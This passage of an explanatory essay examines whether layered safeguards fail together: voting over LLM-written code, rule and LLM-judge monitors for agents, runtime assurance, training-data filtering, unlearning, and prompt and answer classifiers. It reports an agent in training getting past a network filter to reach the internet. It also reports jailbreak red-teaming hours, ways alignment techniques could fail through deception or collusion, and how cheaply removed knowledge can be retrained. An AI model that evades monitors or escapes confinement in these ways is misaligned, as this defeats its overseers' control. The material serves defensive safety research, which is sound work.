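That comparison understates the dependence. One poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, so about 85 of its failures would have coincided with another program's by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about five expected if failures were independent. The count was also 419 for the Python programs and for the Pascal programs, which suggests that the inputs were the same.

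The published figures fit a simple picture in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three with a majority vote then fails on those inputs whenever it contains at least two of the 18. This is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups, and

(5,406 ÷ 17,296) × 419 = 131

which is also the average number of failures that Ron and colleagues measured for a group of three.

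Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much too large. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them all. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

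Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs on average. Voting therefore achieved two-thirds of that reduction, but left more than 400 times as many failures as independent programs would have.

Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one poor program. If the same pattern holds, removing that program leaves an average of about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a group. Ron and colleagues describe their results as the strongest evidence to date that this kind of programming is a useful engineering strategy. Their test campaign also identified 27 programs that did not need to be grouped with others. A project without a trusted reference program could not have identified them, however, and for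 such a project voting is worthwhile protection against choosing the worst one.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification may contain an unusual trap, so the result needs checking on other problems. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three kinds of prompt, five times for each combination, giving 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, two-thirds of them edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

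They then compared programs in pairs. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independent failures would overlap on F₁F₂/T tests on average. For example, two programs that each fail five of 20 edge cases would share 1.25 failures on average. If they share four, the excess is about 3.2 standard deviations. The average excess was 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases, so the programs' failures were more alike on the inputs where a designer would most want an independent check. On ordinary tests, about two-thirds of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain.

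Nogueira and colleagues measured how much correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting by dividing the reliability that voting added by the reliability it would have added if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means that voting added as much as it would have with independent failures, and 0 means that it added nothing.

| How the programs in a group were chosen | Three programs | Five programs |
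|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| With the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using a different model helped far more than using a different language or prompt. Asking one model for five answers and taking the majority produced only about a quarter of the expected gain.

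Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. If the programs had failed independently, it would have reached about 0.95. These levels need some caution because, by the researchers' counts, only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the others. The 0.88 presumably uses a different weighting or set of tests.

The choice of models also mattered. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS reached alone. A weaker model can outvote a stronger one that is right. Designers should therefore measure the reliability of the best single model before combining several.

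The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, without examining its layout. Programs that fail on different tests may still share a cause, so new inputs could make them fail together.

In this study, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Ghanem reports the opposite finding from Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. The two groups used different measures, and Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, so the trend for future models is uncertain. Contest problems also have precise specifications with one correct answer, and Nogueira and colleagues think vaguer real-world tasks would make independent failures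 even less likely.

### Two judges, or a judge and a list of rules

A second learned component can also check the first one's output. Software agents can delete a database or publish a password with one command, so some operators place monitors between the agent and the system it controls. The preprint *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how such monitors fail together on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One monitor used 174 written rules to match patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models, known as judges, that read the action and gave a verdict.

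| Pair of monitors | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were less accurate than the second judge on their own but much better as a backup to the first. When the first judge missed a dangerous action, the second judge also missed it 49% of the time, while the rules missed it only 12% of the time.

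Yang expresses such results in *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent layers, each with the average miss rate of the real ones, that would miss as many actions as the real ones jointly miss. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate rates (for two layers, the square root of their product), then

n = ln P / ln g

The value of n would be 2 for two fully independent layers and 1 for two equally accurate layers that always failed together. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. For the rules and the judge, g is 0.119 and n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = 2.1.

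Some verdicts referred the action to a person for review. If these count as misses, every pair of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4, and every combination of rules and a judge scored between 1.9 and 2.1. Pairing a judge with one from another vendor did no better, with scores of about 1.3. Elsewhere in the study, counting referrals as catches instead of misses lowered one judge's miss rate for dangerous actions from 9.8% to 1.4% and reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right choice depends on whether a person is available to review the action, which Yang could not determine from the data.

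A monitor's own accuracy was a poor guide to its value. Yang added rules that cut the rule list's misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. They helped only on actions that the judges already caught easily.

Independence also doesn't make up for poor detection. The standard rules missed 52.9% of one collection of actions from a field they didn't cover. Even if those misses were completely independent of a judge's, the rules would let through about half of what the judge missed, which is no better than adding a second judge.

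The study has one author, who also developed the rule system, and its three main collections came from the same project. Yang could not establish that the rules and the judges were independent, and for three of the four pairs the sample was too small to show independence even if it existed. On a collection from another team, the rules and judges scored only about midway between complete dependence and independence. The actions were also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who can choose the inputs may look for ones that both monitors miss.

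### A simple controller in reserve

A written rule can transfer control to a backup as well as block an action. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller runs a machine and a switch monitors the machine's state. The switch transfers control to a simple controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it. Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*.

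Consider a car with a learned controller and a simple emergency brake. If the car travels at speed v, the brake takes t seconds to act, and it then slows the car at rate a, the distance needed to stop is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres. The learned controller may issue any command while the nearest obstacle is further away than d plus a margin for the time between checks. Engineers do not need to know how often the learned controller is wrong, or why, so runtime assurance is especially suitable for components whose fragility nobody can measure.

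ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, a practice for using this approach in aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It describes how to place monitors and recovery functions around a complex function so that the safety argument depends on the parts engineers can assure. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a related system, which takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground and then gives it back.

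The switch works reliably only if its information is accurate. Suppose the car's distance measurements are 20% too high. It then brakes when the measured distance to the obstacle is 43.3 metres but the actual distance is 36.1 metres, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. If a learned component supplies the distance, the simple controller depends on the kind of component it was meant to guard against.

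Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give a similar example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal picture of its surroundings loses the obstacle, its model predicts a clear path, and the planner may choose that path. A switch that used the same picture would not intervene. Wang and colleagues also warn that a system can suffer common-mode failure when one model both chooses and evaluates actions, because the two functions share data and internal representations.

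Runtime assurance also needs a safe state that engineers can describe. A car can stop, and an aircraft can climb or fly level. Designers have no comparable equation for predicting when a language model's answer will become harmful, so they have to rely on rules and judges such as those that Yang tested.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Learned components tend to be least reliable on inputs unlike those in their training data. An *out-of-distribution detector* is an input filter that identifies such inputs and redirects them. Some detectors use the network's confidence in its answer. Others measure how far an input lies from the training examples.

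As with other filters, the benefit of a detector for unfamiliar images depends on how many of the errors those images cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. If a network misreads half of the unfamiliar images and one in 1,000 of the familiar ones, unfamiliar images cause a third of its errors. A detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar images then prevents 30% of all errors. If it also flags 5% of familiar images, about 98% of its alarms are false. That might be acceptable if flagged images are passed to a person, but not if a car brakes at every alarm.

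Detectors can share weaknesses with the network they protect. A detector that relies on the network's confidence will let an input through if the network is very confident about a wrong answer. A detector that measures distance using the network's internal features can miss an unusual image if those features omit what makes it unusual. Separate equipment, such as a sensor that detects fog or a dirty lens, avoids this problem, but only for conditions the designers anticipated.

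### Two standards

Existing safety standards are poorly suited to learned components. Under aviation software guidelines, for example, developers should trace code to written requirements, but the weights of a trained network do not correspond to any particular requirement.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which gives guidance on the data, safety requirements and evidence for AI in road vehicles. It supplements older standards on equipment faults and on functions that are inadequate even when nothing breaks. ISO can issue a "publicly available specification" (PAS) like this one faster than a full standard, but must later convert or withdraw it.

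SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint aviation standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, which was still a draft in early 2025. They limited its first version mainly to components that finish learning before they enter service, so that the network in use is the same one an authority approved.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

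Companies that build self-driving cars disagree about how diverse a car's sensors should be. Tesla began selling cars without radar in North America in 2021, and its driving software relies on cameras. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive by sight, that roads are designed for it, and that extra sensors can make a car less safe because its software must resolve conflicts between their readings. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put them in every car and collect far more driving data. Supporters of using several types of sensor reply that cameras, radar and lidar work on different physical principles. Darkness and glare affect cameras much more than they affect lidar, and radar works better than either in fog.

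The point about disagreement has some merit. Suppose cameras and lidar each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and lidar misses 5% of those that the cameras miss. A car that brakes when either detects something would miss one obstacle in 200,000. But if each sensor also reports an imaginary obstacle once in 1,000 miles, the car will brake for nothing about twice as often as it would with one sensor, and sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash. Designers can reduce this by combining the measurements more carefully, but the software that does this is often another learned component, which can also fail.

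A more defensible advantage of lidar is that it measures distance directly, so a simple written rule can stop the car for any solid object ahead, including one that no network recognises. A car that learns to estimate distance from images has no such check unless it also calculates distance another way.

In October 2024, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The crashes are consistent with the argument for more sensors, but four cases alone don't establish a failure rate, and the drivers were supposed to be supervising. The companies' overall crash records don't settle the dispute either, because their cars also differ in software, maps, supervision and where they drive. A fair comparison would require training the same system with and without lidar and testing both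 versions on the same roads.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers use *alignment* techniques to make systems behave as people intend. Some developers plan to combine several techniques because none is dependable alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether this provides defence in depth or whether the techniques would fail together.

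Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The table covers five of them. The first two train a model to give answers that people or another AI system rate highly. In *weak-to-strong* training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In *debate*, two models argue before a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

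| Might this condition defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns to deceive early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
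| Narrow retraining causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three techniques are the cheapest to add to current training methods, and they share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries a high risk. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so they recommend research on combining the two, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. The other two techniques are an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and a method in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai find these promising but expensive, and doubt that competing companies would pay for them.

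The table records whether a condition might defeat a technique, but not how often. Suppose a condition arises 10% of the time and the techniques never fail without it. When it arises, each technique fails with probability f, independently of the others.

| f | One technique fails | Three techniques all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.01% |

Two extra techniques hardly help in the top row but make failure 100 times rarer in the bottom row, even though all three share the same weakness. Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it brings a "non-negligible chance" of failure, which could describe any of these rows. Their analysis gives good reason to distrust a calculation that multiplies failure rates, but it can't be used to estimate how much extra techniques help. They call it exploratory, and its entries are their own judgements based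 on published work.

Another difficulty is that most of these techniques change the same model. They strengthen one component, whereas a containment building is a separate layer that still stands after the reactor core has failed. Later training can also reduce the effects of earlier training, so even techniques with different weaknesses may not act as separate layers.

The measurements of code and monitors support Dung and Mai's general point, since a judge worked best when paired with a rule list, which works differently. Dung and Mai deliberately left monitoring and safety evaluations out of their comparison, but consider them promising additions because they differ so much from training methods.

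Researchers could test the argument directly by training one model with each technique and a third with both, then giving all three the same difficult cases. If the third model failed nearly every case that the better of the other two failed, combining the techniques would have added little. Such a test could cover changes in training data or attempts to provoke misbehaviour, but it could not easily cover extreme capability or skilled deception, because researchers would first need a model that had them.

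## Removing a dangerous capability from a model or filtering around it

A language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and some of what it learns could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Its developer faces the choice that Kletz put to the designers of chemical plants. The hazard is the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, and each prompt is a demand. The developer can keep the knowledge out of the model, or leave it in and block the prompts and answers that involve it. In Kletz's ranking, the first would be inherent safety and the second active protection.

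Researchers call the first option "data filtering", which is confusing because the second option also uses filters. Data filtering removes documents from the training data before the model is trained, so it is removal at source. An input filter screens the prompts that people send to a finished model.

The choice also depends on who runs the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send prompts. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run these *open-weight* models.

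### Keeping documents out of training

A model acquires most of its knowledge during *pretraining*, when it processes hundreds of billions or trillions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Developers then shape how it responds through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on much less text. To keep a subject out of the model, they have to find the documents about that subject among hundreds of millions of others before pretraining starts.

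*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for removing documents about weapons-related biology from a model's training data. In the first stage, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program searched the whole training collection for those terms. Over 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further checking and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated the probability that each remaining document was about the dangerous subject, and the filter dropped those above a threshold. Because the keyword search handled most documents, the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model.

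The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had found, about 8% of the collection, including many harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

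O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing subject back to the models. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with protections added after pretraining could withstand. But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of their pretraining data, and the researchers concede that it is not a large amount. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing time. The harmless collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. A truly dangerous one might need rarer expertise, though nobody has measured how much harder it would be to make.

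### Documents or single words

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if only two sentences on it are about the dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving related subjects such as biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

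The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. Among their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the one trained with token replacement predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For filtering whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models, although 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

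Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no visible effect on more distant subjects. It also left some models giving confident, false answers about medicine, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A substance removed from a chemical plant can no longer have any effect there, but a model can still answer questions about things it has no knowledge of. Developers therefore also have to train such a model to decline these questions.

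Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions. After this training, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. However, filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train them to answer some medical questions and refuse others.

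Commercial practice seems to be less specific. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that a recent language model's developers filtered out sexual content and personal data, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future training. Some other companies say they filter for dangerous subjects, but O'Brien and colleagues found in a 2025 review that none of these statements explained precisely what the company had removed or how it had checked the result.

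### Unlearning

*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge after a model has acquired it. One common method fine-tunes the model until dangerous text produces something like random noise in its internal calculations, while leaving the calculations for other text nearly unchanged. This takes much less computation than training a new model on filtered data.

Unlearned knowledge often comes back quickly, sometimes after only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. This suggests that unlearning mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves much of the knowledge in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues restored some of it just by fine-tuning models on ordinary encyclopedia text with no special biology content, which soon defeated a related method called *circuit breaking*. Models trained on filtered data gained no such knowledge from the fine-tuning. A company that adapts an open-weight model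 to its own documents could therefore undo a protection like circuit breaking unintentionally, much as a chemical plant can lose a safety system through neglect.

The size of filtering's advantage is less certain. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the placeholder method took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered documents and found a gap of more than ten times. The two teams used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of recovery, and O'Brien's models were almost four times larger. Rathi and Radford found that the gap widens as models grow, so model size might explain part of the difference.

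### How durable is removal?

Several studies from late 2026 examine what it takes to put the knowledge back. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences the way a language model learns from sentences. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of five sizes.

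Filtering worked better in the larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' predictions about mutations improved for both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models achieved 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. Most of the measured loss was in one family, the retroviruses, so the average may not represent other viruses well.

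Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost capability. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing time cost between $47 and $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien's argument about scarce data barely applies to proteins, since public databases contain millions of sequences.

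Larger models cost more in dollars to restore, but the studies disagree about whether they are harder to restore in relative terms. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a proportion of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite when they measured how well their models predicted protein sequences. One possible reason is that Maiwald's team gave models of every size the same amount of training data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

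A developer can also combine filtering with training against the unwanted text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. If a similar factor applied to the $50 estimate, the cost would be about $1,000, which would deter a curious amateur more than an organised group. The method can make the model slightly worse at predicting the text it is meant to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

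In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation for these results. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still learn new material at different speeds. In tests on O'Brien's own models, such differences were enough to erase or reverse filtering's advantage. Rosati and colleagues also prove that the amount of information removed from a model cannot by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it.

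Their fine-tuning runs lasted 293 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, and they ran each test only three times. The tests therefore don't show how the models would compare after long retraining. But they do show that slow relearning under one procedure doesn't guarantee slow relearning under another. Rosati's criticism concerns retraining and doesn't affect the finding that filtered models contain less of the targeted knowledge when developers release them.

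### Classifiers on prompts and answers

The AI company Anthropic leaves the knowledge in its models and filters their inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of this system. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about which subjects are allowed and which are forbidden. Language models use the rules to write many example prompts and answers, and Anthropic adds altered versions of these examples, along with many harmless conversations. It trains two classifiers on this data. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and retrain the classifiers without retraining the model itself.

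The 2025 system refused 0.38% of ordinary requests and required 23% more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with two main changes. The classifier now reads each answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless without the question. A check that uses much less computation also selects which conversations the classifier needs to read.

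The first check is a *probe*, a weighted sum of numbers the model already calculates while producing its answer, so it can monitor every conversation with almost no extra computation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation and the system combines the two scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Since the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself at this stage, Anthropic can make it very sensitive without annoying many users. The probe's and classifier's errors were also less alike than those of two classifiers, which fits Yang's finding that a judge works best with a different kind of monitor.

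Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions by looking for a method that would work on eight forbidden questions about weapons. In the table, a weakness is serious if one method produced answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
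|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest version uses much less computing. If the rebuilt 2025 design added 23% to the computing needed to run a model, as the original did, the newest version would add less than 1%. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, but most of that improvement must have come from something other than the new design, because the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%. At 0.05%, the system still refuses about 500 requests in every million, though some of those refusals may be correct.

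The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Attackers found one serious weakness in the newest version in about 198,000 attempts. At the rebuilt 2025 design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would also have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, if weaknesses turned up independently. The newest version is probably more robust, but one weakness is too few to establish by how much. Anthropic also designed the system and ran the test, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

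### Attackers who choose their inputs

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe on a fixed collection of about 7,000 conversations in which earlier attackers had sought information about weapons. The probe missed roughly 1.4% of them, and the probe and classifier together missed fewer. These figures help compare designs but don't predict how often a new attacker will succeed.

A person attacking a model chooses what its defenses must withstand, whereas lightning surges are not selected to break a power supply. The table uses invented numbers for a filter and a fixed set of test prompts.

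| Kind of prompt | Share of the test set | Filter misses | Share × misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Disguised request | 9.5% | 2% | 0.19% |
| A rare kind that the filter handles badly | 0.5% | 60% | 0.30% |
| All | 100% | | 0.58% |

The filter misses 0.58% of the test set. An attacker who discovers the rare kind will send only that, and the filter will then miss 60% of what the attacker sends, about 100 times the test-set rate. A larger test set with the same composition would make the 0.58% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 60%.

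Attackers adapt to each new defence, so a filter that stops every known attack may still fail against the next one.

For this reason, measuring how much work an attack takes makes more sense. Testers found four methods that got the rebuilt 2025 design to answer all eight questions with at least half the usual detail, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such method against the single classifier that reads prompt and answer together, after 100 hours, and none against the newest version in about 1,736 combined hours. These figures depend on who is searching. The paid testers found no single method that worked on all eight questions against the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

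Removal has the same difficulty, because whoever retrains a model chooses the text and the procedure. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs can establish only a lower bound on how badly a model might behave. Rosati, for example, tried a different procedure and got a different result. Neither removal nor filtering comes with a failure rate that a safety engineer could multiply by another, so designers have to compare them by hours of searching, dollars of computing and the scarcity of suitable data.

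### Who holds the weights

The comparison comes out differently depending on who runs the model.

| Protection | The company runs the model | The user holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on prompts and answers | The company can improve them at any time, and pays to run them on every conversation | The user can leave them out |
| Unlearning | Users can't fine-tune the knowledge back unless the company lets them | A short period of fine-tuning may undo it |
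| Filtered training data | The knowledge is missing, but a document in the prompt can supply it | The user needs suitable data, skill and some computing time to restore it |

External classifiers are separate programs, and as Maiwald and colleagues point out, a person with the model's weights can remove them. Doing so is free, while restoring missing knowledge takes at least some expertise and money, even if only $50. For open-weight models, this is a good reason to prefer removing the capability, and to start early, because a developer can't withdraw every copy of a model after people have downloaded it.

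The case for classifiers is stronger when a company runs the model itself. The company controls every conversation, can fix a weakness once someone finds it, and can let approved scientists ask questions that it refuses to others. It can also filter the training data, so that a prompt that gets past the classifiers reaches a model containing less dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing material. Maiwald and colleagues describe another option, in which training confines the dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights. The developer can then produce versions of the model with and without those weights.

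Removal also gives more power to the few organisations that train large models. Anyone who runs a model can add a classifier, but only somebody with the training data, computers and expertise can decide what a model never learns. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods could remove historical events or political views. Word lists can remove particular facts, and better classifiers increasingly make it possible to remove more abstract ideas. Users may have no way to tell that somebody removed an event from a model's training data, whereas a refusal would at least show them that the topic is restricted.

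### Where the chemical plant is a poor guide

The Bhopal plant could have operated without its tank of methyl isocyanate, but dangerous knowledge is rarely so easy to separate from useful knowledge. A vaccine researcher and a person trying to make a virus more infectious need many of the same facts. Filtering training data therefore removes useful science if the filter is strict and leaves dangerous material in if it is loose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers data filtering effective against some capabilities, but lists cost, errors and possible damage to the training data as obstacles.

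A model can use knowledge it has never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt, whereas a chemical plant without methyl isocyanate can't release any. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that experts could answer from memory and gave the models a short scientific summary containing each answer. With the summaries, models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking was weak against retraining but better than filtering at preventing the models from using the summaries, so the two methods partly covered each other's weaknesses. No combination they tested withstood retraining and supplied documents together.

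How much this matters depends on where the documents come from. A person who already has the right paper can read it without a model, so O'Brien and colleagues think the extra help from a model would often be limited. The concern is greater for an agent that can search the internet by itself, collect dozens of papers and explain them to somebody who would not have known what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites access to tools like internet search as a reason why changes to training can't guarantee safety on their own.

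Unwanted abilities can also appear without any obviously dangerous training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image-generating models still produced unsafe images after a classifier had removed every image it judged unsafe from their training sets. The rate was 23.1% when the remaining images came from the web. Further training on entirely safe images raised the rate again, perhaps because it made the models better at producing realistic pictures of any kind. An image model can combine familiar elements into something absent from its training data, so this result may not apply directly to precise scientific facts. But it does mean that developers who filter a model's training data have to test the model again after every later stage of training.

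Finally, removing facts does not change what a model tends to do. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering had worked for knowledge of biology, but when other teams filtered out insulting or harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. They suggest that a model needs particular facts, found in few documents, to explain a laboratory procedure, but needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. It may even need some examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. This explanation is still a hypothesis, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

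### Removing access instead of knowledge

The distinction between knowledge and behaviour matters most for agents. An agent that can repair software can also recognise many of the flaws an intruder would exploit, and a developer can't remove the ability to exploit flaws without weakening the ability to repair them. The developer can instead limit what the agent can access.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped all tool use by its most capable models after an agent in training found a gap in a network filter and reached the public internet (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after it had used teams of agents to look for ways out and fixed the flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The company said it should for now train such models "with no internet access"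 (The Hans India, *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*).

This is close to what Kletz recommended, because an agent can't misuse a connection that doesn't exist. But the September agent was not supposed to have live access either. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web and relied on the filter to confine it to that copy. The new arrangement still uses a stored copy, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes several layers of isolation around it. The main change is the number of barriers an agent would have to cross. Outsiders can't easily judge how good those barriers are. In a separate review earlier in 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

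The restriction also applies only to training and evaluation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of a policy statement that OpenAI published in November, explains that employees who use the models for their own work can give them access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. For this work, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, restrictions built into its systems and real-time monitoring.
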